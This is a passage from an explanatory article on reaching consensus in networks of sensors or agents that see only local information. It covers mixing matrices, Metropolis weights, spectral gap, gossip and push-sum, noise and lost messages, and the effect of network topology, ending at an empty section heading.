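# Coordination in large agent networks from local information: consensus, distributed optimisation and hostile neighbours

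## Agents, neighbours and global goals

Coordination from local information is the problem of getting a large group of robots, sensors or programs to reach a group-wide result when each member knows only its own situation and what a few others report to it. Control engineers meet the problem in fleets of vehicles, computer scientists in networks of processors, and statisticians in panels of experts who revise their opinions after hearing one another. How much a member must know about the network beyond its own links depends heavily on the goal.

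In a field of temperature sensors, the goal may be for every sensor to hold the mean of all the readings. Averaging reduces the effect of noise. If the noise is independent and Gaussian with variance σ², the mean of n readings is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true temperature, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. The sensors could send every reading to one central computer, but each would have to maintain a route to it, which is very hard when sensors move or links fail. Flooding, in which every sensor passes on every reading it has received, needs no central computer but makes each sensor store the data of the whole network. *A Scheme for Robust Distributed Sensor Fusion Based on Average Consensus* (Xiao, Boyd and Lall, 2005) proposes a method in which each sensor keeps only one running number. Each sensor repeatedly sends its number to the sensors in range and replaces it with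 a weighted average of its own number and theirs.

An *agent* is any unit that holds a state, exchanges messages and updates itself, here a sensor. In the *communication graph*, points are agents and links show who can hear whom. Two linked agents are *neighbours*, and an agent's *degree* is the number of neighbours it has. In one *round*, every agent sends its messages, receives its neighbours' messages and updates. The *diameter* is the largest number of hops between any two agents by the shortest route. Information travels one hop per round, so the diameter limits the speed of every method. Olshevsky points out in *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs* (2014) that n agents in a line have a diameter of n − 1, so no rule can guarantee to bring all agents close to the average in fewer than n − 1 rounds.

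### One round as a matrix

Suppose there are only three sensors, A, B and C, in a line. B hears both of the others, while A and C hear only B. They read 15, 27 and 24 degrees, so the mean is 22. A standard rule, the Metropolis weights, puts on each link a weight of 1 divided by (1 + the larger of the two degrees at its ends). Both links here join a sensor of degree 1 to a sensor of degree 2, so both get 1/3. Whatever weight remains, each sensor puts on its own value:

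| | weight on A's value | weight on B's value | weight on C's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's next value | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B's next value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C's next value | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

After one round the sensors hold 19, 22 and 25, and after two rounds 20, 22 and 24. From then on, the difference between 22 and the values at A and C shrinks by a third in every round, although no sensor has information about how many sensors there are.

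This table is the *mixing matrix* W. Each row sums to 1, so every new value is an average of old ones. Each column also sums to 1, so the total stays at 66 and the sensors can all agree only on 22.

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales a particular pattern of values. W has the eigenvalue 1 for the pattern in which all sensors hold the same value, because averaging equal values doesn't change them. It has the eigenvalue 2/3 for the pattern in which A is as far below the mean as C is above it. It has the eigenvalue 0 for the pattern in which B is off in one direction and A and C are each off by half as much in the other, so one round removes that pattern completely. The *spectral gap* is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues other than that first 1. Here it is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The sensors reach agreement faster when the gap is larger.

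The *Laplacian* L describes the graph without any choice of weights. It has each agent's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each link, so for the three sensors its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The second smallest is the *algebraic connectivity*, and the tutorial *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) describes how larger values go with faster agreement. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate parts of the network, so without the link between B and C the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 2. For the three sensors, W equals the identity matrix minus L/3. On any undirected graph, subtracting a small enough multiple of L from the identity gives a usable mixing matrix.

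### Origins

The statistician Morris DeGroot described the averaging rule in 1974 for a panel of experts, each of whom replaces his opinion with a weighted average of the panel's opinions, with weights that express trust. In the 1980s control theorists studied agreement among processors that work without a common clock. The work from this period that later papers cite most often is Tsitsiklis (1985), *Problems in decentralized decision making and computation*, an MIT doctoral thesis that they usually date to 1984. The subject took its present form in the control theory of the early 2000s. The physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues had simulated particles that each steer by the average heading of nearby particles, and had seen whole groups align. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, explained this mathematically.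 A year later Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, related the performance of such rules to the algebraic connectivity. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, combined this work in one framework. Chebotarev (2010), in *Comments on "Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems"*, replied that closely related results on the underlying graph theory had already appeared in 2000 and 2001.

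### Four kinds of goal

**Any common value.** Vicsek's particles need a shared heading, and any heading will do. To reach this goal, it is enough for each agent to take the plain mean of its own value and its neighbours' values. Well-connected agents have more influence on the value they agree on. The three sensors settle on (2 × 15 + 3 × 27 + 2 × 24)/7, about 22.7, because B has more neighbours and its high reading gets extra weight. When links come and go, the result also depends on the order of the changes, which is why Xiao and colleagues rule the method out for computing an average.

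In average consensus, the agents must agree on the average of their starting values. Olfati-Saber and colleagues call this a constrained problem and stress that every agent must cooperate to solve it. If C never moves from 24, A and B also finish at 24, so the agents agree, but not on the average. If two agents stay fixed at different values, the network cannot reach agreement. Agents may also lie, which the sections on hostile neighbours cover.

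**The minimum of a sum of private costs.** Each agent has a cost function that only it knows, and the group looks for the single value that minimises the total cost. If each sensor's cost is the squared distance between the common value and its own reading, the total is smallest at the mean, 22, where the deviations cancel. If the cost is the plain distance, the best value is the median, 24. Olshevsky uses the same two cases to show that averaging is a special case of this much wider problem, which also has uses in network resource allocation and message routing. Each agent knows which way its own cost falls, but it must also end up at the same value as its neighbours.

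**Breaking symmetry.** Some tasks require agents to make different choices. A group may need exactly one leader, or neighbouring radio transmitters may need different channels, a problem computer scientists call graph colouring. Another task is to find a maximal independent set, a group in which no two agents are neighbours and to which no other agent can be added without breaking that rule. *The Locality of Distributed Symmetry Breaking* (2012) studies several such tasks.

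If two identical agents share one link, start in the same state and follow the same deterministic rule, they send and receive the same messages and make the same updates in every round, so neither can become the only leader. Halpern and Petride (2007), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Global Function Computation*, credit Dana Angluin (1980) with one of the first proofs that deterministic leader election is impossible when agents may share names.

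If agents have unique names, they can choose a leader by forwarding the largest name they have heard so far, and the agent with the largest name becomes the leader. Olfati-Saber and Murray treat leader choice in this way, as agreement on a maximum. Random choices also work, and Olshevsky notes that a randomised election takes essentially as many rounds as the network's diameter. Once there is a leader, the agents can also compute the average easily. They build a tree of links rooted at the leader, send partial averages and counts up the tree, and send the answer back down. Repeated averaging is still useful because tree schemes stop working when the links change arbitrarily, while averaging with whichever agents are in range handles such changes much better.

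### What "no global knowledge" can mean

Papers often call an algorithm "local" or "distributed" because its messages pass only between neighbours. That leaves open what each agent has to know before it starts. Four levels are worth keeping apart, and each includes the ones above it in this list:

1. The agent knows its own state and its neighbours' messages.
2. It also knows its own degree and its neighbours' degrees.
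3. It also knows the number of agents, or a bound on that number or on the diameter.
4. It also knows a spectral number of the whole graph, such as the algebraic connectivity or the spectral gap.

Agents on **rung 1** can do less than it may seem, but they can still do useful things. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2010), in *Distributed anonymous discrete function computation and averaging*, studied nameless agents that have no global information, not even an upper bound on the number of nodes. In one of their examples, an alarm, each agent shows 1 if it has detected something or has heard a 1 from a neighbour, and otherwise shows 0. In a connected network of n agents, every display is correct within n rounds. But an agent that still shows 0 can never be sure that its display is final, because news of a distant detection may not have reached it yet. Plain neighbour averaging is also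 possible on this rung.

**Rung 2** only requires each agent to tell its neighbours its degree, which is enough to set the Metropolis weights. Xiao and colleagues point out that no agent needs to know anything else about the graph, not even the number of agents. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) uses the same weights for a team of learning agents, which can set them locally in two rounds of communication. In the three-sensor example, sharing degrees changes the result from 22.7 to 22.

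One-way links make rung 2 harder to reach. An agent that broadcasts can count the messages it receives but not the agents that hear it, so *Computation in Anonymous Directed Dynamic Networks* (2026) distinguishes agents that know their number of listeners before they send from agents that learn it late. Some requirements fit the ladder badly. *Geometric Bounds for Convergence Rates of Averaging Algorithms* (2020) describes a fixed-weight rule for which an agent needs no information about its neighbours' degrees but must know an upper bound on its own degree at all times, including in the future.

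**Rung 3** adds speed and the ability to stop. With a bound on the diameter, the agents in the alarm example can stop after that many rounds and rely on the result. A bound on the number of agents also allows a simple averaging rule, with a weight of 1/n on every link. The rule still works if n is an overestimate, but it converges more slowly. If the three sensors allow for ten agents and use 1/10, their spectral gap falls from 1/3 to 1/10.

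Olshevsky used the same knowledge, a bound on the number of agents n, to set the size of a momentum term, which pushes each value further in the direction it has just moved. The number of rounds then grows in proportion to n, whereas the best earlier guarantee grew with n². The bound must be within a constant factor of the true n. Olshevsky considers this a mild requirement, because if a network starts with a known number of agents, more than 80% of them must fail before that number is wrong by more than a factor of five.

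The word "local" has a different meaning in the theory of distributed graph algorithms, where it means that an agent needs information only from a short distance away, and so only a few rounds. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes the standard model, LOCAL, in which every agent starts with a unique name. *The Locality of Distributed Symmetry Breaking* assumes that the agents also know upper bounds on their number and on the largest degree. These algorithms are still on rung 3 even though they use only nearby information. However, a method by Korman, Sereni and Viennot converts algorithms that need such bounds into ones that do not.

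**Rung 4** is where methods are most often called "distributed" without fully being so. *Distributed Consensus of Linear Multi-Agent Systems with Adaptive Dynamic Protocols* (2011) points out that designing many agreement protocols requires at least the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplacian, and that an agent would have to know the entire graph to compute it. A designer who knows the graph can compute the eigenvalue beforehand and give it to every agent, but the agents cannot run such a protocol unaided, and the value is out of date as soon as the links change. Olshevsky makes the same criticism of much of the work that uses memory to speed up averaging.

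For a slower variant of the Metropolis weights, Olshevsky proves that the spectral gap exceeds 1/(71n²) on every connected undirected graph. An agent that knows n can therefore use this bound in place of the true gap, but the bound is extremely conservative. For the three sensors it is 1/639, while the true gap with these weights is 1/4. Methods that adjust themselves as they run are designed to avoid needing either a map of the network or such a conservative bound, and are covered in the section on choosing gains and step sizes.

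The ladder ranks only what agents know about the network's shape. Whether they have names or leaders, or can make random choices, matters separately. *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks* (2022) shows that nameless agents without a leader can compute only what depends on the proportions of the starting values, while a known number of leaders lets them work out counts as well. For example, three sensors that read 15, 27 and 24 have the same proportions and mean as six sensors with each of those readings twice. Without a leader, the sensors can therefore find the mean but not how many of them there are. The following sections give each algorithm's rung and any names, leaders or random choices it also needs.

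## Reaching agreement by averaging with neighbours

The three sensors of the previous section found their mean by a rule that works on any connected network with two-way links. Write xᵢ(t) for the value that agent i holds after t rounds. In the next round the agent computes

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢᵢ xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The sum runs over the agent's neighbours, wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on neighbour j's value, and wᵢᵢ is the weight it puts on its own. The Metropolis weights of the previous section are wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ)), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two agents' degrees, and wᵢᵢ is 1 minus the sum of the weights on the neighbours. Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, adapted them from the Metropolis algorithm, a method of random sampling. Agents can recompute the weights in every round. The rule is on rung 2 of the ladder and needs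 no names, leader or random choices.

Suppose four agents stand in a line and hold the values 0, 4, 8 and 20, with mean 8. Every link connects to at least one agent of degree 2, so it gets the weight 1/3.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 4 | 10.67 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 5.33 | 10.22 | 14.22 |
| 5 | 4.89 | 6.70 | 9.28 | 11.13 |
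| 10 | 6.95 | 7.56 | 8.44 | 9.05 |
| 20 | 7.88 | 7.95 | 8.05 | 8.12 |

Agent 3 started at 8, the mean, but moved away from it in the first round because it could not tell from the information it had that 8 was the mean.

### Why the total stays the same

Since an agent's weights add up to 1, the update can also be written as xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)). Each link then works like a pipe between two tanks, carrying its weight times the difference between the values at its ends. In the first round, 4 units flow from agent 4 to agent 3, because their values differ by 12 and the weight is 1/3. Agent 3 sends 1.33 units to agent 2, and agent 2 sends 1.33 to agent 1, so agent 2 stays at 4.

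The Metropolis formula gives both ends of a link the same weight, so whatever one agent gains through a link, the other loses. The total of the agents' values therefore stays at 32 in every round, and if the agents ever agree, it must be on 32/4 = 8. This argument assumes that both ends follow the rule, and the section on faulty or hostile neighbours covers agents that don't.

### Why the disagreement shrinks, and how fast

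Let J be the matrix that replaces every value by the average. All its entries are 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Let δ(t) be the disagreement, the list of the agents' deviations from the average, which at the start is (−8, −4, 0, 12). The mixing matrix W leaves a list of equal values as it is, so it acts only on the deviations: δ(t+1) = Wδ(t). The deviations add up to zero, so Jδ(t) is zero too, and subtracting it changes nothing:

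δ(t+1) = (W − J) δ(t)

This form is useful because W − J has the same eigenvalues as W, except that the eigenvalue 1 associated with all agents holding equal values becomes 0, so the remaining eigenvalues describe only disagreement. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026) state in their tutorial, *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, that if each row and column of W sums to 1, the agents reach the average from any starting values if and only if all eigenvalues of W − J are below 1 in absolute value.

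For the line of four, the remaining eigenvalues are 0.805, 0.333 and −0.138. The first belongs to a pattern in which the two ends of the line lie on opposite sides of the mean. The other two patterns fade within a few rounds, and from then on the disagreement is multiplied by 0.805 each round. From any start, 22 rounds are enough to cut the disagreement a hundredfold, since 0.805 to the power 22 is under 0.01. The start 0, 4, 8, 20 needs 21.

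The spectral gap, 1 − 0.805 = 0.195, gives a quick estimate of the number of rounds needed. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) bounds this number by a multiple of ln(1/ε) divided by the gap, where ε is the fraction of the disagreement that may remain. For a hundredfold cut in disagreement on this line, that ratio is 4.6/0.195, or about 24 rounds. The next section shows how the gap depends on the shape of the network.

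An eigenvalue of −1 can prevent agreement, just as a second eigenvalue of 1 can. For example, if two agents each adopt the other's value at every step, the rows and columns of W add up to 1, but the agents keep swapping values forever. The Metropolis weights rule this out because every agent keeps a weight of at least 1/n on its own value. Xiao and colleagues use this fact to show that no eigenvalue of W is below −1 + 2/n.

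A designer who sees the whole network can choose better weights. On the line of four, a weight of 1/2 on every link lowers the factor from 0.805 to 0.707, so a hundredfold reduction takes 14 rounds instead of 22. Chen and colleagues describe how to find good weights for any fixed graph by convex optimisation. Their method needs the complete list of links, which is knowledge beyond rung 2, and the result holds only until the links change.

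### Unequal weights give a biased value

Under the plain-mean rule, which took the three sensors to 22.7 instead of 22, agents 1 and 4 give their one neighbour a weight of 1/2, while agents 2 and 3 give each of theirs 1/3. The amount gained at one end of a link can therefore differ from the amount lost at the other. Agent 1 gains (4 − 0)/2 = 2 through its link with agent 2, but agent 2 loses only 4/3 through the same link. After one round, the values are 2, 4, 10.67 and 14, and the total has dropped from 32 to 30.67.

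The round preserves a different total, in which each agent's value is counted once for itself and once for each neighbour. This total is 2 × 0 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 20 = 76 at the start and still 76 after the round, so the agents must settle on 76/10 = 7.6. They agree as fully as before, and no agent can tell that the value is wrong.

The same holds for any rule in which each agent's weights add up to 1 but the weights that others put on it do not. DeGroot analysed his panel of experts by treating the weights as the probabilities of a random walk, in which a token moves from agent i to agent j with probability wᵢⱼ. The long-run share of time the token spends at an agent equals that agent's share in the final value, here 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent. An agent's influence thus depends on the whole network, because it comes from how much other agents listen to it and how influential those agents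 are.

### Links that come and go

Robots move and radio links fade, so suppose that on the line of four only the links 1–2 and 3–4 work in odd rounds, and only the link 2–3 works in even rounds. The network is in separate pieces at every moment. With Metropolis weights, each agent that has one working link gives it the weight 1/2, and the values run as follows:

- Start: 0, 4, 8, 20
- Links 1–2 and 3–4: 2, 2, 14, 14
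- Link 2–3: 2, 8, 8, 14
- Links 1–2 and 3–4: 5, 5, 11, 11
- Link 2–3: 5, 8, 8, 11

The remaining disagreement halves every two rounds, a factor of 0.707 per round. This is faster than on the full line with all its links working, and it takes half the messages. Agents with fewer working links put more weight on each one, which here more than makes up for the missing links.

Jadbabaie and colleagues gave the condition that such cases satisfy. They call a collection of graphs *jointly connected* if the graph containing all their links is connected. They proved that agents using the plain-mean rule with two-way links converge to a common value if time can be divided into consecutive intervals of bounded length such that the graphs within each interval are jointly connected.

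Jadbabaie and colleagues based their proof on a theorem by Wolfowitz about long products of matrices. The usual method in control theory is to find one quadratic measure of disagreement that falls in every round, but they showed by computer that for ten agents no single measure of this kind falls under all connected graphs.

Nedić and colleagues give a more direct argument, which follows the spread, the gap between the highest and the lowest value in the network:

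1. Every new value is a weighted average of old ones, so the highest value can never rise and the lowest can never fall.
2. If the links of each interval together connect everyone, then after enough intervals a chain of messages has led from every agent to every other. Each agent's value now contains at least some share β of every earlier value, including the highest and the lowest.
3. No agent can then be higher than (1 − β) × highest + β × lowest, or lower than β × highest + (1 − β) × lowest. The spread has shrunk at least by the factor 1 − 2β.
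4. The same happens over every later stretch of this length, so the spread goes to zero.

The second step also requires every agent to keep some weight on its own value, so that it retains information it has received, and the weights in use must not shrink towards zero. The argument proves convergence but gives only a weak bound on its speed. On the line of four with all links working, agent 4's starting value has a weight of only (1/3)³ = 1/27 in agent 1's value after three rounds. The argument therefore guarantees that the spread falls from 20 to 18.5 in three rounds, but it actually falls to 9.6. The guaranteed share β shrinks exponentially as the network grows, so spectral estimates are preferable wherever they apply.

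Jadbabaie and colleagues left open whether the intervals may have gaps between them. Moreau (2018), in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, a preprint of work published in a journal in 2005, showed that gaps are allowed when links are two-way. The agents reach agreement if, after any given moment, the links that still occur together connect all of them, even if the waits between useful links grow without limit.

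Agreement is harder to guarantee when links are one-way. Moreau's condition for this case is that, in every time window of some fixed length, the combined links give at least one agent a path to all others. This is weaker than Jadbabaie's condition in that one such agent is enough, but the guarantee fails without a fixed window length.

With one-way links, agents can keep influencing one another and still never agree. In one example, agent 1 starts at 0, agents 2 and 3 start at 1, and a listener always moves halfway to the value it hears. Agent 2 listens to agent 1 for four rounds and reaches 1/16, then agent 1 listens to agent 2 once and moves to 1/32. Agent 2 next listens to agent 3 for five rounds, and agent 3 listens back once. Agent 2 keeps alternating between them in this way, listening for one round more each time. Agents 1 and 3 therefore hear agent 2 only when its value is already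 close to their own. Their movements total at most 1/16, so they always stay at least 15/16 apart. Two-way links prevent this, because agent 1 would move towards agent 2 in the same rounds that agent 2 moves towards agent 1.

These conditions guarantee that the agents agree, but not that they agree on the average. With Metropolis weights, Xiao and colleagues prove that the agents reach the exact average as long as the graphs that recur infinitely often are jointly connected. They measure disagreement by the sum of squared deviations from the average. Because the Metropolis matrices are symmetric, no round increases this sum, and a round reduces it whenever two linked agents differ. Any two agents whose link keeps recurring must therefore agree in the long run, and if those links connect the whole network, all the agents must agree.

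Xiao and colleagues add that the disagreement may not shrink at a steady rate unless, for some fixed number of rounds T, the links in any T successive rounds together connect the network. No agent can check any of these conditions, because they depend on links elsewhere in the network and in future rounds.

### Random pairs

Averaging in rounds assumes that all agents act at the same time and can communicate with all their neighbours at once. In *Analysis and Optimization of Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2004) drop the second assumption and let each agent communicate with at most one neighbour per time slot. Algorithms of this type are called gossip algorithms. Those in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) are intended for sensor and peer-to-peer networks whose members have little energy and computing power and constantly join and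 leave.

In the simplest version, an agent wakes at a random moment, picks one of its neighbours at random, and both replace their values with the mean of the two. If agents 3 and 4 meet first, 8 and 20 both become 14. If agents 2 and 3 meet next, 4 and 14 both become 9, and the line holds 0, 9, 9 and 14. The total is still 32. The method is on rung 1 because agents need no common clock and no knowledge of degrees or the rest of the network, yet it finds the exact average. It does require random choices and links that carry messages both ways within one meeting.

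In gossip algorithms, each meeting has its own mixing matrix, and the speed of averaging depends on E[W], the average of these matrices weighted by how likely each meeting is. Because the process is random, the averaging time is defined as the first moment at which the relative error is below ε with probability above 1 − ε. *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (2010) describes how the second-largest eigenvalue of E[W] bounds this time.

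On the line of four, the second-largest eigenvalue of E[W] is 0.913, and each meeting multiplies the expected sum of squared deviations by at most this factor. About 100 meetings, or 200 messages, are enough to cut the typical disagreement a hundredfold. Averaging in rounds takes 22 rounds of six messages, or 132 messages, to do the same. When every agent can reach every other directly, the eigenvalue is 1 − 1/n, according to *Order-Optimal Consensus through Randomized Path Averaging* (2008), so the number of meetings needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

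Averaging is much slower when agents can reach only those physically close to them. Bénézit, Blondel and colleagues report in *Weighted Gossip* that pairwise gossip among randomly scattered sensors needs a number of messages that grows with n². A variant called path averaging collects values along a random route through the network and sends their mean back along it. Under some conditions it needs only about n log n messages, but agents must know which direction to forward a message, and in a mobile network the route may be gone before the mean has travelled back.

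### One-way links

Communication can be one-way, as when a radio with a strong transmitter reaches neighbours whose replies do not reach it. If agent A sends to agent B but receives from no one, no choice of averaging weights lets B use A's value while preserving the total. Each agent's weights add up to 1, so A must put weight 1 on its own value. To preserve the total, the weights that all agents put on A's value must also add up to 1, so B must give it zero weight.

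Nedić and colleagues cite a proof that if agents broadcast to whoever can hear them and update by a deterministic rule from the messages they receive, no protocol reaches the average on all such networks. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that every agent knows how many others hear it. Agents could learn this number by first exchanging hello messages, all sent at the same high power so that each agent can judge its distance to the others.

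*Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information* (Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke, 2003) introduced the method that uses this knowledge, *push-sum*, which control engineers also call ratio consensus. Every agent keeps two running totals: a sum s, which starts at its own value, and a weight w, which starts at 1. In each round, it splits both totals equally among itself and the agents that hear it. Its new totals are the sums of the shares it kept and received. Its estimate of the average is s/w.

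Let the four agents form a one-way ring, in which 1 sends to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, and let agent 1 also send to agent 3. Agent 1 makes three shares and the others make two. The first round gives:

| | Sum s | Weight w | Estimate s/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 2.4 |
| Agent 3 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 4.5 |
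| Agent 4 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 14 |

The sums still add up to 32 and the weights to 4, because every agent hands out exactly what it had. The sums settle at 7.38, 4.92, 9.85 and 9.85, so they never agree. The weights settle at 0.92, 0.62, 1.23 and 1.23, and each agent's ratio of sum to weight approaches 8. The sums are uneven because some agents have more influence in the network than others, the same effect that produced 7.6 earlier. The weights start out equal and become uneven in the same way, so dividing by them removes the effect.

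Nedić and colleagues prove that this works by showing that the estimates follow an ordinary averaging rule. Agent 3's new estimate, 4.5, is the average of the old estimates 8, 4 and 0, weighted in the proportion 1/2 : 1/2 : 1/3. The spread argument therefore applies to the estimates, even when links change, provided that the links appearing in each interval of some fixed length together give a path from every agent to every other. The estimates can only agree on the average, because if they all equal some value c, every sum equals c times the weight beside it, and adding these up gives 32 = 4c, so c = 8.

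In the original version, as Bénézit and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps half of its sum and weight and sends the other half to one agent picked at random from the whole network. Because it sends to only one agent, it does not have to count its listeners, but it must be able to reach any agent in the network. Bénézit and colleagues extend the proof to connected networks of any shape and to agents that act at different times, as long as every agent always keeps some part of its own sum and weight. They used this result to turn path averaging into a one-way method. In simulations on scattered sensors, the one-way method needed more iterations than path averaging but fewer messages overall, since nothing has to travel back.

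Push-sum can compute other quantities if the agents start with different values. If one agent starts with weight 1 and the rest with weight 0, the ratios converge to the total of the initial sums, as *Convergence Rate Analysis of Ratio Consensus Algorithms with Column-Allowable Matrices* (2026) points out. If every sum also starts at 1, that total is the number of agents. This requires a leader, which is consistent with the previous section's result that nameless agents without a leader can learn proportions but not counts.

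### Noise and lost messages

Suppose every message arrives with a small random error that is zero on average. Chen and colleagues describe two effects. The disagreement between agents stops shrinking at some finite level, because each round of averaging shrinks the differences left by old errors while new errors arrive. The network's average drifts as a random walk with no limit, because the rule preserves the total and so every error that enters it stays. If the four agents each pick up an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 per round, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 after 100 rounds, while the agents remain in close agreement.

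Agents can counter noise in the messages they receive by giving their neighbours less and less weight over time. They then agree on one fixed value, but it is correct only on average over many runs. Agents can also keep the result near the true average by mixing their starting values back into their updates. Rounding values to save bandwidth introduces similar errors. With ordinary rounding, these errors may all be in the same direction, whereas rounding up or down at random, with suitable probabilities, makes them cancel on average.

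Lost messages do more damage when only one direction of an exchange fails. If agent 3 receives agent 4's value in the first round but agent 4 does not receive agent 3's, agent 3 gains 4 units that agent 4 does not lose. The total becomes 36, and later rounds bring every agent to 9. In push-sum, a lost message removes part of both the total sum and the total weight. If agent 4's first message to agent 1 is lost, the sums add up to 22 and the weights to 3.5, so all estimates converge to 6.29.

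*Convergence Rate Analysis of Ratio Consensus Algorithms with Column-Allowable Matrices* describes a remedy for lost messages. Each agent sends the running total of everything it would have sent so far under push-sum. The receiver subtracts the last total it received from that sender and adds the difference, so the next message that arrives also delivers whatever was lost before it. The receiver must therefore be able to tell its senders apart and store a pair of numbers for each.

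## How network structure affects agreement

The line of four agents took 22 rounds to cut its disagreement a hundredfold. In larger networks the same cut can take anywhere from one round to millions, depending mainly on how the agents are linked.

In a ring, every agent has two neighbours, so all Metropolis weights are 1/3 and each agent takes the plain mean of three values. The mixing matrix's largest eigenvalue below 1 is 1/3 + (2/3)cos(2π/n). For 10 agents it is 0.873, and reducing disagreement a hundredfold takes 34 rounds. For 100 agents it is 0.9987, and the same reduction takes about 3,500 rounds, although a message can reach the far side of the ring in 50 hops.

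On a ring, the pattern of disagreement that fades slowest is a single smooth wave, with high values on one side and low values on the other. In each round, each link transfers a third of the difference between the values at its ends. If the ring doubles in size and the wave keeps its height, the difference across each link halves, while the surplus that must move from the high side to the low side doubles. The number of rounds therefore quadruples, so it grows in proportion to n², where n is the number of agents.

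| Network | Neighbours per agent | Rounds for 100 agents | Rounds for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 3,500 | 35 million |
| Grid with opposite edges joined | 4 | 58 | 5,800 |
| Random network | 4 | under 41 | about 40 |
| Complete graph | all others | 1 | 1 |

The random network has as many links as the grid, but its agents reach agreement at a speed that hardly depends on the network's size. Joel Friedman proved that in almost all large networks whose agents each have four random neighbours, the second eigenvalue of the matrix of links is close to 2√3, or 3.46. With weights of 1/5, the second eigenvalue of the mixing matrix is about (1 + 2√3)/5 = 0.893, however large the network is. Families of networks with a fixed degree and a spectral gap that does not vanish as they grow are called *expanders*.

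Expanders have no bottleneck. Removing two links is enough to cut a ring of 10,000 agents in half, and removing 200 is enough for the grid, but halving the random network requires removing more than 1,000. The drawback is that neighbours in a random network may be far apart. Sensors that can reach only others within radio range form a network much more like the grid.

### Shortcuts and small worlds

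In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz proposed a model that lies between a ring and a random network. Each agent on a ring starts with links to its k nearest neighbours on either side. Every link is then *rewired* with probability p, meaning one end moves to a random agent. In their simulations, the average distance between agents fell sharply as p rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, and hardly changed after that. So a few rewired links are enough to make a large network a "small world", in which any two agents are a few hops apart.

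A few shortcuts do not necessarily make agreement fast, even when they shorten many routes. Adding a single link to a plain ring, for example, leaves its algebraic connectivity λ₂ exactly unchanged, wherever the link goes. The ring has two equally slow patterns of disagreement, a wave and the same wave shifted a quarter of the way round. For any added link, some mixture of the two has the same value at both ends of the link, so the link has no effect on it and the mixture fades as slowly as before.

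Olfati-Saber (2005), in *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks*, measured the effect of more rewiring. He used a form of averaging common in control engineering, in which each value moves continuously at a speed equal to the sum of its differences from the neighbours' values. Disagreement then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₂t). For 1,000 agents with k = 5, and so 5,000 links, he saw no significant change in λ₂ for p below 0.01, which corresponds to about 50 rewired links. λ₂ began to climb steeply at about p = 0.1. At p = 0.68, it had risen from 0.0022 to 3.3, a 1,500-fold gain with no added links. His plots for this network run up to gains of about 1,600, so a tenfold gain from light rewiring would hardly show on them. The large gains, though, need so much rewiring that little of the original ring remains.

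Olfati-Saber and colleagues give a smaller example with 100 agents and 300 links, where the small-world network agreed about 22 times faster than the regular one. The regular network needed 1,000 links to match that speed, or 20 neighbours per agent instead of six.

Olfati-Saber conjectured that the best possible gain in algebraic connectivity from rewiring a regular ring into a small-world network grows at least in proportion to the number of agents. *The Laplacian Spectra of Graphs and Complex Networks* (2011) reports a partial proof, which gives small-world networks a lower bound far above the ring's algebraic connectivity. *Fast Consensus Topology Design via Minimizing Laplacian Energy* (2024) shows that the ring's algebraic connectivity is of order k³/n², but leaves open whether small-world networks reach order k³/n.

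Algebraic connectivity (λ₂) is a good predictor of how quickly a network reaches consensus, but not the only one. Across a set of real-world networks, *Communicability Angles Reveal Critical Edges for Network Consensus Dynamics* (2015) found a correlation of −0.79 between λ₂ and the average time to consensus. Link density and average distance predicted the time better, though λ₂ mattered much more among networks of equal size. *Consensus, Cohesion and Connectivity* (2016) applied λ₂ to an experiment in which people had to reach consensus over different networks. Their times varied with λ₂, and the largest improvement came from adding a little randomness to highly clustered networks. This differs from Olfati-Saber's result, perhaps because the first links between clusters widen a very narrow bottleneck.

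When agents train a shared model, they may not need full agreement. *Beyond spectral gap (extended)* (2023) found that the spectral gap predicted training loss poorly on an image-recognition task. The "effective number of neighbours", which measures how much averaging reduces noise around each agent, predicted it better.

### Hubs, delays and oscillators

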